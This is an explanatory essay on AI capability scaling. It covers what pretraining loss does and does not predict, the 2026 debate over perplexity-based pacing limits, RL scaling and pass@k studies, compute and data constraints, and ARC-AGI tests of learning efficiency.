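Because the loss is a logarithm, a fall of 0.088, or 4.4%, means the model gives the correct token about 9% more probability on average. Over a passage of 1,000 tokens, these gains multiply, making the whole passage about 10<sup>38</sup> times more probable.

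### Why lower error does not reveal which abilities appear

The loss is an average over every token, and most tokens depend little on any particular skill. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a certain kind of calculation. If a model learns to do it and the probability it assigns to those tokens rises from 10% to 90%, its average loss falls by only 0.0022, a fortieth of the fall in the example above. The rest could come from other skills, or from slightly better predictions of punctuation.

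Errors also compound over long tasks. Raising a model's accuracy per step from 80% to 95% raises its success rate on a 20-step task from about 1% to 36%. If someone tracks only completed tasks, this gradual improvement looks like the sudden appearance of a new ability.

OpenAI's history shows that the pretraining loss is little help in predicting which specific abilities a model will have. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives log-perplexities for several base models (models after pretraining only). Log-perplexity is another name for the pretraining loss, here measured on private code that the models had not seen. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make productive use of written reasoning, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki stresses that nobody could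 tell beforehand that these abilities would appear at these values, and expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 without knowing what they will be.

If researchers can't predict which abilities the next fall in loss will bring, they also can't use the scaling curve to rule out a particular ability, such as continual learning or forming new scientific concepts. Both of these could appear at some level of loss, or neither might ever appear, and a smooth scaling law is compatible with either outcome.

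### The dispute over perplexity as a yardstick

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, also reads the figures from OpenAI as rare confirmation from a closed lab that pretraining had not stopped improving. There had been reason to doubt this. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, so most of OpenAI's progress in between came from later training stages.

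The loss then began to fall much faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a report for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. At the faster rate, going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take less than six months.

Whether that rate can last depends on what caused it. The LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute at once. If so, much of the jump would not repeat. OpenAI also attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a smaller extent to automated research. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape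 of the curve is partly a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could be a source of error. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. A plot against dates cannot separate the effect of larger runs from that of better algorithms.

OpenAI also wants to use the measure for policy. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They favoured using Pachocki's measure, with labs agreeing not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

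Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but found it a poor basis for a limit because it ignores reinforcement learning. He compared losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives his figures for four OpenAI models:

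| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, yet scored 130, 133 and 140. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most.

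Kaplan also warned that labs could manipulate perplexity, and that a limit on it would push them towards heavier RL. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) illustrate the manipulation with a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to any token containing a Z. They still favour a limit as one measure among several.

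Comparing labs is also difficult, because each uses its own test data and way of splitting text. Microsoft avoided this problem by running its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set, with OpenAI's permission, and reported 0.819.

The two companies disagree more about the policy than about the evidence. Pachocki had already listed as a weakness of perplexity that it does not account for later training. Both sets of figures imply that current methods can improve through either better pretraining or more RL on a base model that hardly changes.

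### How reinforcement learning scales

Pretraining loss has no natural upper limit on how much data can go into lowering it, but the usual measure of RL is a success rate, which cannot pass 100%. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri, Madaan and colleagues spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time on finding the shape of the curve. It was an S, which they described with

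*R*(*C*) = *R*<sub>0</sub> + (*R*<sub>max</sub> − *R*<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + (*C*<sub>mid</sub>/*C*)<sup>*s*</sup>)

*R*(*C*) is the success rate after RL compute *C*, *R*<sub>0</sub> is the rate before RL, and *R*<sub>max</sub> is the ceiling. *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and *s* sets how steeply the curve rises. A model that starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, a midpoint of 1,000 processor hours and *s* = 1 would reach 40% after 1,000 hours. It would reach 56% after 10,000 hours and 59.6% after 100,000, so the last 90,000 hours would add less than four percentage points.

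The researchers could predict the result of a run of 100,000 hours from its early part, so RL with a stable recipe is about as predictable as pretraining. The ceiling on a run's performance depends on the recipe and the model. Many design choices only changed how quickly a run approached its ceiling, but computing the network's final outputs with more numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Larger models also had higher ceilings. A flattening RL curve is therefore weak evidence that RL itself can't produce further gains.

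Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) gives a more pessimistic estimate of how much compute RL needs. Ord compared two charts OpenAI published for o1, one showing its score on a mathematics competition against RL compute and the other against test-time compute. The RL line was about half as steep, so an improvement that takes 100 times more test-time compute would take about 10,000 times more RL compute. Ord estimated that matching the improvement from one step in the GPT series, which took roughly 100 times more pretraining compute, would take a millionfold increase in RL compute. One reason is that a pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit of information, even after an attempt of many thousands of tokens, while pretraining gives the model something to learn from at every token.

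Labs could afford to multiply their spending on reinforcement learning (RL) at first because it began as a tiny share of training costs. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase costs as much as ten pretraining runs. Ord concluded that the rapid gains of the first reasoning models would be hard to sustain.

The 2026 figures fit the first half of this argument better than the second. OpenAI said o3 used about ten times as much RL training compute as o1. In Kaplan's comparison, the score rose 6.5 points from o1 to o3, compared with 15.5 from GPT-4o to o1, which looks like diminishing returns. But overall capabilities began improving faster when RL arrived. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI's April 2026 report *Have AI capabilities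 accelerated* finds an acceleration in three of four measures and links it to reasoning models.

The later gains also needed less compute than Ord's multiples suggest. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, according to Kaplan. Outside estimates for GPT-4, which finished training in 2022, are around 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Ord's calculation holds the training recipe fixed, but recipes have improved. Larsen and colleagues go further and find it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers, though they give no experiment that would establish this.

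### Compute, money and better algorithms

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency, grows about tenfold a year. They get this figure by multiplying three annual trends. Compute per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, spending on chips grows by a factor of about 2.5, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same performance to about a third. The product, 1.5 × 2.5 × 3, is 11.25, which they round down to ten. If this growth lasted ten years, effective compute would increase by a factor of ten billion.

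Algorithms account for 45% of that growth on a logarithmic scale, more than either better chips or higher spending. "Scaling" in this sense therefore already includes a steady flow of new ideas. Genewein and colleagues attribute the gains largely to many small improvements that add up, and much less to breakthroughs such as the transformer. The view that scaling will be enough assumes that these small improvements will continue, but it doesn't require a new paradigm.

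Researchers estimate algorithmic progress by measuring how much compute it takes to match an old result, such as the image recognition accuracy of a well-known 2012 network. But a method that matches an old result with less compute won't necessarily achieve a better one.

Spending cannot keep growing 2.5 times a year for long. In a decade it would grow about 9,500-fold, so a company that now spends $10 billion a year would have to spend $95 trillion, most of the world's annual output. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if spending stopped growing, better chips and algorithms would still cut the cost of a given AI task at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost less than $1,000 in ten years, even if no better model ever appeared.

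Kaplan's disclosure is a reason for caution about such extrapolations. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. Starting from the estimate for GPT-4, that trend gives 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP for a leading model in 2026, but most of that year's Claude models used less than a fiftieth of this. Other companies may have trained on a larger scale, but some of the year's most capable models evidently used far less compute than the trend gives. Algorithms contributed more to Claude's capabilities than the trend in raw compute would suggest.

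The amount of future compute is easier to predict than how much it will improve AI systems' abilities. If each new ability takes a constant multiple of the compute needed for the previous one, tenfold growth in compute each year produces only steady progress, whereas progress is exponential if ability grows in proportion to compute. Genewein and colleagues think anything in between is possible.

### When human text runs out

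Under the Chinchilla formula, larger models need more text, but the supply of human-written text is limited. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens. They expected developers to use all of it some time between 2026 and 2032.

At 20 tokens per weight, 300 trillion tokens are enough for a model with 15 trillion weights, which would take about 3 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP to train. That is about 270 times the upper figure for most of the 2026 Claude models, a gap that would take about four years to close if training compute grew fourfold a year. In practice, developers would run out of text sooner, because they train smaller models on many more tokens per weight to make them cheaper to run. But they can also reuse text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues,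 2023) found that training on the same text up to four times is almost as good as training on new text, after which the benefit fades. *Context Scaling* (Qiu, 2026) describes high-quality natural data as increasingly scarce and lists repeated passes, better filtering and synthetic data as ways to ease the scarcity.

Synthetic data is text or other material that a program generates. Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that when generated text replaces human text, models trained on the output of earlier models, generation after generation, gradually lose the rarer features of the original data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that adding generated text to the human text avoids this loss, which is known as model collapse.

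How much a model can learn from generated data depends on whether something outside the model checks that data. If a model proposes a million proofs and keeps those that a proof checker accepts, the selected proofs contain information the model did not have before. The same is true of code that passes tests. AlphaZero could learn chess entirely from games against itself because the rules determine who wins. Genewein and colleagues expect that models may get past the data shortage fairly smoothly by training on their own interactions, in simulation and in the real world.

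Without such a check, a model can rephrase what it has learned, which may make training more efficient, but it cannot produce the birthday of someone who appears in no record. A model trained in a simulated factory can learn from it only what the simulation's programmers knew about factories. A shortage of text is therefore a small obstacle in mathematics and programming, but a larger one in management or diplomacy, where few people write down how they reached a decision and the consequences take years to arrive.

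### A trillion times more compute

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagined that computers in 2020 had suddenly become a trillion times more powerful, an increase of 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs). He asked whether researchers could then have built transformative AI with the methods they already had. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

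Kokotajlo sketched five projects. One trains an enormous network on both text and a huge library of computer games. Another organises many copies of a giant language model to break problems into parts, much as scaffolds now do. A third reruns evolution, with simulated creatures that compete and reproduce until intelligence appears. A fourth scans a human brain and trains a network to fill in what the scan missed. The fifth lets a program search through millions of engineering designs in detailed physical simulations. Kokotajlo did not claim that all five would work, and the argument needs only one of them to.

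The number comes from a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of the time. Cotra used comparisons from biology, which ranged from 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for the computation one human brain does up to adulthood to 10<sup>41</sup> for all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. A trillion times the compute of GPT-3 is about 3 × 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP, and Cotra estimated roughly even odds that this would be enough. Kokotajlo thought the odds should be far higher, which would make the expected date earlier.

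Nobody has run any of these projects, and complicated systems rarely work as first planned. The simulated creatures need a world rich enough to reward intelligence, and someone would have to design that world, however much compute was available. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to Cotra's method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that AGI would probably arrive through a method that uses compute quite differently from a brain or evolution, so biological totals are almost no help in estimating how much compute it would need.

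A trillionfold increase is also far off. Chips and spending alone, growing 3.75-fold a year from 2020, would take until about 2041 to supply it, and spending will slow down before then. Tenfold yearly growth in effective compute would supply it by 2032, but almost half of that growth comes from algorithms tuned to today's training, such as better transformers, which do not speed up simulated evolution.

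Evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything, so insight into intelligence cannot be strictly necessary if there is enough computation. Insight would instead reduce the amount of computation needed. An idea can therefore be "missing" even if current methods could reach AGI without it. If they needed 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP to do so, they would still be insufficient for practical purposes.

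### Many copies of a human-level system

A second argument for scale starts from a system that has already reached human level. Genewein and colleagues list advantages such a system would have over people, which grow with compute. It could run faster and take in several books in seconds. Developers could copy it along with everything it had learned, pause it, and restart it on other hardware. Copies could share what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights, whereas people have to explain things to one another.

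To count as superintelligent by their standard, the copies would have to outdo, say, 50,000 experts working for ten years, which is 500,000 years of work. Doing that much work in one year would take 500,000 copies at human speed, or 50,000 at ten times human speed. At present rates of growth, a lab that could run a single copy of an AGI would be able to run that many within six years.

One objection is that a large group's output is not simply the sum of what its members could do alone. A group of 50,000 has more than a billion pairs of members who might need to exchange information, and large organisations spend much of their time coordinating. Identical copies should coordinate more easily than people because they share knowledge, terminology and goals. But they also share blind spots, so a thousand copies that check a proof may all miss the same error.

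Some steps in a project also have to happen in order. If they make up a tenth of the work, even unlimited workers can finish the project at most ten times faster. Running each AI copy faster shortens the steps that consist of thinking, but running a drug trial or manufacturing a chip takes as long as before.

A group's ability also depends on how good each member is. In 1999 more than 50,000 people voted on moves in an internet chess game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. They had strong young players to advise them and made Kasparov work very hard, but they lost. An AGI need only match the median person, so many copies of one would not automatically equal a group of experts. Unlike the voters, each copy could spend years studying a speciality, and developers could then duplicate the best.

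That last step requires a system that can become an expert through study and practice, as a person can. If the copies have frozen weights and cannot gain lasting skill from their work, a million of them will stop improving at the same point. The argument for getting from AGI to superintelligence is strong, but it assumes that the AGI can already learn continually, one of the abilities that current methods may lack.

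## Training experiments on what models learn and how far it generalises

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the main fault of current models is weak learning. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". Generalising means performing well on cases unlike those seen in training.

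Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, but Sutskever thinks models resemble the first. He also suspects that developers choose RL tasks similar to the benchmarks they want to do well on. If so, part of the gap between test scores and practical usefulness comes from the choice of training tasks, which developers can change without new ideas.

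### How much data people and models need

Sample efficiency is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A child who hears 20,000 words a day hears about 110 million words by age 15. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or roughly a trillion words, which is nearly 10,000 times as many. DeepSeek-V3 trained on about ten times as much text as Chinchilla.

Comparing how many words children and language models learn from is not entirely fair to the models. Models learn dozens of languages and more law, medicine and programming than any 15-year-old knows. Children also learn from what they see, and by some estimates a four-year-old has taken in more raw data by sight than a language model's training text contains. But children born blind also learn to speak and reason, so visual data can't explain most of the difference in how many words children and models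 need.

Transformer's comparison of a teenage driver with Waymo gives an even larger ratio. At 30 miles an hour, the teenager's 50 hours of practice cover 1,500 miles, and Waymo's 200 million miles are more than 130,000 times that. The ratio overstates how much driving the system needed, because the cars drive mainly to carry passengers and could drive well long before they reached that total.

Evolution might explain the human advantage. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement, which our ancestors relied on for hundreds of millions of years. He recalls that at five he could already recognise cars well enough for driving. Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared us specifically for them, yet people still learn them from few examples. Sutskever infers that people have a better general learning method. This is plausible but not conclusive, because mathematics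 may draw on much older abilities, such as language and a sense of space.

Sutskever says it would help to have a value function, which estimates during a task how well it is going. Standard RL scores a model only at the end of a task, perhaps after thousands of steps. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, and a learner driver can sense a bad turn without an examiner. But Sutskever thinks value functions would only make RL faster, and that RL could achieve the same results without them. He believes some further principle explains human learning, and he has ideas about what it is, but he declined to discuss them.

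### Whether inefficient training matters

Patel gives the best reply to Sutskever in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. Patel says, without deriving the figure, that models in training are a millionth as sample-efficient as people. But a developer pays for training only once, so if training costs $1 billion and the model then serves ten billion sessions, the cost is ten cents per session. Users care about how quickly the model learns within a session, and this has improved as labs have done more RL. A model that could hold six months of work in its input might learn a job without any change to its weights.

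Patel argues that inefficient training works only for tasks that a lab can easily repeat many times. A thousand copies of a model can attempt the same programming task, each in an identical copy of the software, but Amazon would block them if they all tried to make the same purchase on its website. Patel thinks this helps to explain why models learned to use ordinary websites and applications more slowly than they learned to program, even though a program can easily check whether an order went through. Labs can build replicas of popular websites, and AI systems that program well make this cheaper.

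Nobody can build a replica of an election or a new rocket company for practice. For such work, a model has to learn from a few real cases or carry over skills from tasks it could practise. Labs are betting on the second approach, and Patel says whether it will work is an open empirical question. The answer depends partly on whether RL gives a model new abilities or only makes it better at using those it has.

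### The dispute over pass@k

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RL using pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, pass@*k* is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

Suppose a test has two problems. Before RL, a model solves the first on 10% of attempts and the second on 2%. After RL, it solves the first on 90% and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 has risen from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts, the original model almost certainly solves both problems, so its pass@256 is over 99%, while the trained model's is only 50%. RL has made the model far more useful to somebody who wants one answer, but the model can now solve fewer problems.

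Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with models of up to 32 billion weights. RL-trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, the largest base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 hard problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The base model also assigned high probability to the solutions the RL-trained model wrote. The researchers concluded that RL mostly sharpens a model, making it more likely to give good answers that it could already produce.

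Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept the measurements but not the conclusion. In a typical training run, the model attempts each problem eight times. If one attempt succeeds, the chance of success per attempt is probably around 1/8, so the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) is already almost 100%. Further training on that problem can barely raise pass@256, but it narrows the range of solutions the model tries, which can make other problems unsolvable. Overall pass@256 may therefore fall even when training has produced real gains.

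They found such gains in a model with seven billion weights. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during ordinary RL, though a larger number went the other way. When the researchers trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Those updates had no correct solution to reward, and worked purely by making the wrong attempts less likely. The researchers then designed a method that gives the most weight to problems the model rarely or never solves:

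| Test and measure | Before RL | Standard RL (GRPO) | RL weighted towards unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, pass@1 | 64.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| MATH-500, pass@256 | 96.2% | 93.0% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2025, pass@1 | 7.4% | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| AIME 2025, pass@256 | 53.3% | 46.7% | 63.3% |

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the ten-point gain over the base model is three problems. Failing 256 times also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem, since a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing all 256. The results still show that much of the loss Yue and colleagues measured came from a training recipe rather than from RL itself.

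Longer training may also matter. In *ProRL*, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science questions and logic puzzles. The trained model succeeded on some tasks where the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it made. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest, and much smaller in the mathematics it already did well.

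Two other papers from 2026 support sharpening. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a model with about a billion weights through RL on school mathematics. First-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the share of problems solved within 256 tries rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take the 94.5% as proof that the model already had the knowledge, but a starting figure that high leaves little room for RL to show anything new. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found that RL added little to the accuracy of one model with 14 billion weights when the base model's response began with the right cue. The models before and after RL differed most in the first few tokens of a response and largely agreed after that.

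### Whether RL can combine skills

A model's pretraining data may contain almost anything, so it is hard to prove that an ability is new. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this problem by inventing the skills. They taught a model functions with uninformative names, such as func_16, that transform strings of letters. One function might reverse a string and another might repeat it, so applying both to "cat" gives "tactac". The model learned each function separately and then had to predict the results of combining them without seeing their definitions.

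A blog post about the experiment, *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), reports that RL on single functions did not teach the model to combine them. Adding some problems with two nested functions did teach this, and the model could then handle deeper nesting than it had been trained on. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers to the same problems did not have this effect. On easy problems, the base model caught up with the RL-trained model as the number of attempts grew, as Yue and colleagues had found, but with three or more functions the RL-trained model kept a large lead. The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, if the model already knew the basic operations.

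In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) obtained a different result with arithmetic problems that use arbitrary symbols in place of numbers. In some problems, the model must find the result of a list of operations, which is easiest by working forwards. In others, it is given the result and must find the starting number, which is easiest by working backwards. They fine-tuned models on one or both strategies and then applied RL to longer problems. The score of a model that had seen both rose from 47.0% to 95.7%, because it learned which strategy suited which problem. A model that had seen only forward solutions stayed at about 11% on the problems suited to working backwards, because RL never produced the backward strategy.

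In a further test, each problem had several parts, and each part after the first used the previous answer. RL extended this skill to longer chains if the fine-tuning data had included two-part examples, but achieved nothing otherwise. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge the tension with Yuan's result. The results may differ because Yuan's model practised on combinations of two functions, whereas the RL problems in *Select and Improve* had at least three parts. If a model fails every attempt, standard RL has no success to reinforce.

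Two experiments with larger or better-controlled models favour Yuan's side. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing mathematics problems so that the second needed the answer to the first, and used them to train models with 4 to 30 billion weights. On chains of three problems, the smallest model scored 69%, compared with 40% after RL on the original problems alone, and the largest scored 78%, compared with 58%. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) used an artificial language of rewriting rules for which they knew the whole pretraining distribution. The paper's conference summary reports that RL combined simple rules into larger procedures that the model then reused, but only if pretraining had organised the rules into procedures rather than just exposing the model to them separately.

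These experiments leave little reason to treat sharpening existing skills and gaining new abilities as opposites. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) connects the two through compounding errors. At 80% accuracy per step, a 50-step chain succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts, so 256 attempts will almost always all fail. At 95%, it succeeds about once in 13. RL that only made familiar steps more reliable would therefore make a practically impossible task feasible.

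Problems that need a new kind of step are harder. In *OMEGA* (2025), a benchmark of mathematics problems, RL produced strong results on separate skills, but accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) tested models that write programs to simulate moving objects. RL raised success from near zero to 60–70% on unpractised combinations of skills, but success stayed near zero on qualitatively different motion, such as special repeating paths. If this limit holds for the largest models, they will need another source of new strategies, which could be broader pretraining, far more exploration, or a method not yet devised.

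### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Similarly, a pretrained model might predict its data well without learning the principle that produced them. Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) by training a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Given part of an orbit, the model predicted the next positions almost perfectly.

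Under Newton's law, the gravitational force between two bodies is proportional to *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub>/*r*<sup>2</sup>, where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. To test whether the model had learned anything equivalent, the researchers fine-tuned it on a small number of forces and had it predict others. A model that already represents gravity should need few examples. Its predictions were poor. When the researchers used a program to search for the formula that best described them, it found complicated expressions that were unlike Newton's and changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The same search recovered the correct law from the predictions of a comparison predictor that had access to the true state of each system.

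Vafa and colleagues concluded that the model had learned rules of thumb for its particular task. But the task could be done without knowing about forces, because a planet's orbit is close to an ellipse, and an ellipse can be continued from a part of it. Johannes Kepler used ellipses to describe planetary motion accurately decades before Newton explained it. The experiment shows that accurate prediction is not sufficient evidence that a model has learned a deeper law, but it does not show that learning to predict can never lead to one.

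In *From Kepler to Newton*, Ziming Liu and colleagues (2026) had a transformer predict planetary positions as continuous numbers instead of tokens, and added noise to its training inputs so that it would tolerate small errors. It then learned to fit ellipses. When they also limited its input to the most recent positions, it could no longer fit the whole curve and instead developed an internal representation of force. The transformer was evidently capable of learning Newton's physics, but the researchers had to limit its input, which built in the assumption that the future depends only on the present state. An AI system that had to discover an unknown law would need to find such assumptions itself.

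### The Apple puzzle study

Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple (2025) caused a much more public argument with *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, four kinds of puzzle whose difficulty they could raise gradually. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, so three discs take seven moves and ten take 1,023.

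On easy puzzles, models without long reasoning did as well as or better than the reasoning models. Reasoning helped at medium difficulty. Once the puzzles passed a certain size, accuracy fell to zero for both kinds of model. Close to that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi barely helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make around a hundred correct moves in that puzzle, but went wrong after about four in a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11. The researchers suggested that the river-crossing puzzle is rarer in training data.

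Alex Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), made two main objections. The first was that the longest solutions could not fit within the models' limit of 64,000 tokens. The second was that the river-crossing test included cases with no solution, those with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, and the models scored zero for not solving them. When Lawsen instead asked models for a program that prints the moves, they solved the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs.

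The second objection is correct, but the first explains only part of the failure. The ten-disc solution takes about 10,000 tokens, at roughly ten per move. That is well below the limit, yet the models were already failing. Compounding errors are a more likely cause, since even a model with 99% accuracy per move has almost no chance of completing all 1,023 moves. Writing the program tests memory more than planning, because the program appears in many textbooks.

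Later experiments found different results for the two puzzles. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, found that reasoning models still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when they could solve it in stages. But the models handled river crossings with more than 100 pairs when the tests included only solvable cases. Elliot Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, completed the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without long reasoning, calling it several times for each move and choosing the move by vote. People had divided up the task and supplied the strategy, so the model did no planning. The result still shows that ordinary software can remove the collapse in accuracy without any change to the model.

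### What small and older models can show

Small experiments let researchers control the training data. Abdulsalam and colleagues could tell that a procedure was new because they knew everything the model had seen. Nobody outside the leading labs can do this for a frontier model, and the labs themselves would find it hard to search trillions of tokens for every hint of an idea. (Training a larger model only on texts from before some discovery is one way to regain part of that control.)

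Positive results from small models carry over to large ones better than negative results do. If RL can teach a model with a few billion weights to combine skills, it can probably do the same for a larger one. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found no new strategies, but they trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 1,024 problems for at most 1,000 steps. Frontier labs train far larger models on a much wider range of tasks, and larger models can also reach a higher maximum performance through RL. Chen and colleagues likewise caution that their results come from one training set and models of about seven billion weights.

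A negative result is stronger evidence if it persists as models grow. Yue and colleagues found the same crossover in models from 7 to 32 billion weights, so it is unlikely to be specific to one model, but they tested nothing close to the size of a frontier system. The Apple study compared several models from one generation, so it could not show whether the point of collapse changes between generations. Repeating the same puzzle on each new generation would show this.

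The way frontier developers train their models is evidence of poor sample efficiency, independent of any results from small models. These developers use trillions of tokens and build large numbers of RL tasks, which would be a waste of money if their models could learn a trade from a few months of ordinary experience.

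## Tests of broad ability and unfamiliar problems

Researchers can test how efficiently a model learns by giving it a problem it cannot have practised and measuring how much experience it needs to solve it. This is more direct evidence than the size of the model's training set.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, made the case for such measurements in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Developers can raise a system's skill at almost any task by adding training data or hand-written rules, so skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence. Chollet instead defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some weighting factors, it is the average, over a range of tasks, of

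generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty increases as a task's solution differs more from anything in the practice material. Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the information it takes in while learning. If Sutskever's two programming students started with the same knowledge, the one who practised for 100 hours would count as far more intelligent than the one who needed 10,000 hours to reach about the same skill.

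An exact calculation would require the length of the shortest program that solves each task, which no general procedure can find. Chollet's practical substitute was a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, that require little prior knowledge and give the solver little experience to learn from. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. In one public puzzle, the inputs show winding green lines on a black background, and the outputs are identical except that every area the lines completely enclose is yellow. Solving it takes only basic ideas, such as the difference between inside and outside, and no language or school knowledge.

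ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, says that people can solve 100% of the puzzles. This means that at least one person solved each puzzle, but the average person scores lower. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, an online post, cites a study in which 1,729 crowd-workers averaged 76% on one set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 64% on another.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the ARC-AGI test may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzles rather than general intelligence.

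### From 3% to 96% in eighteen months

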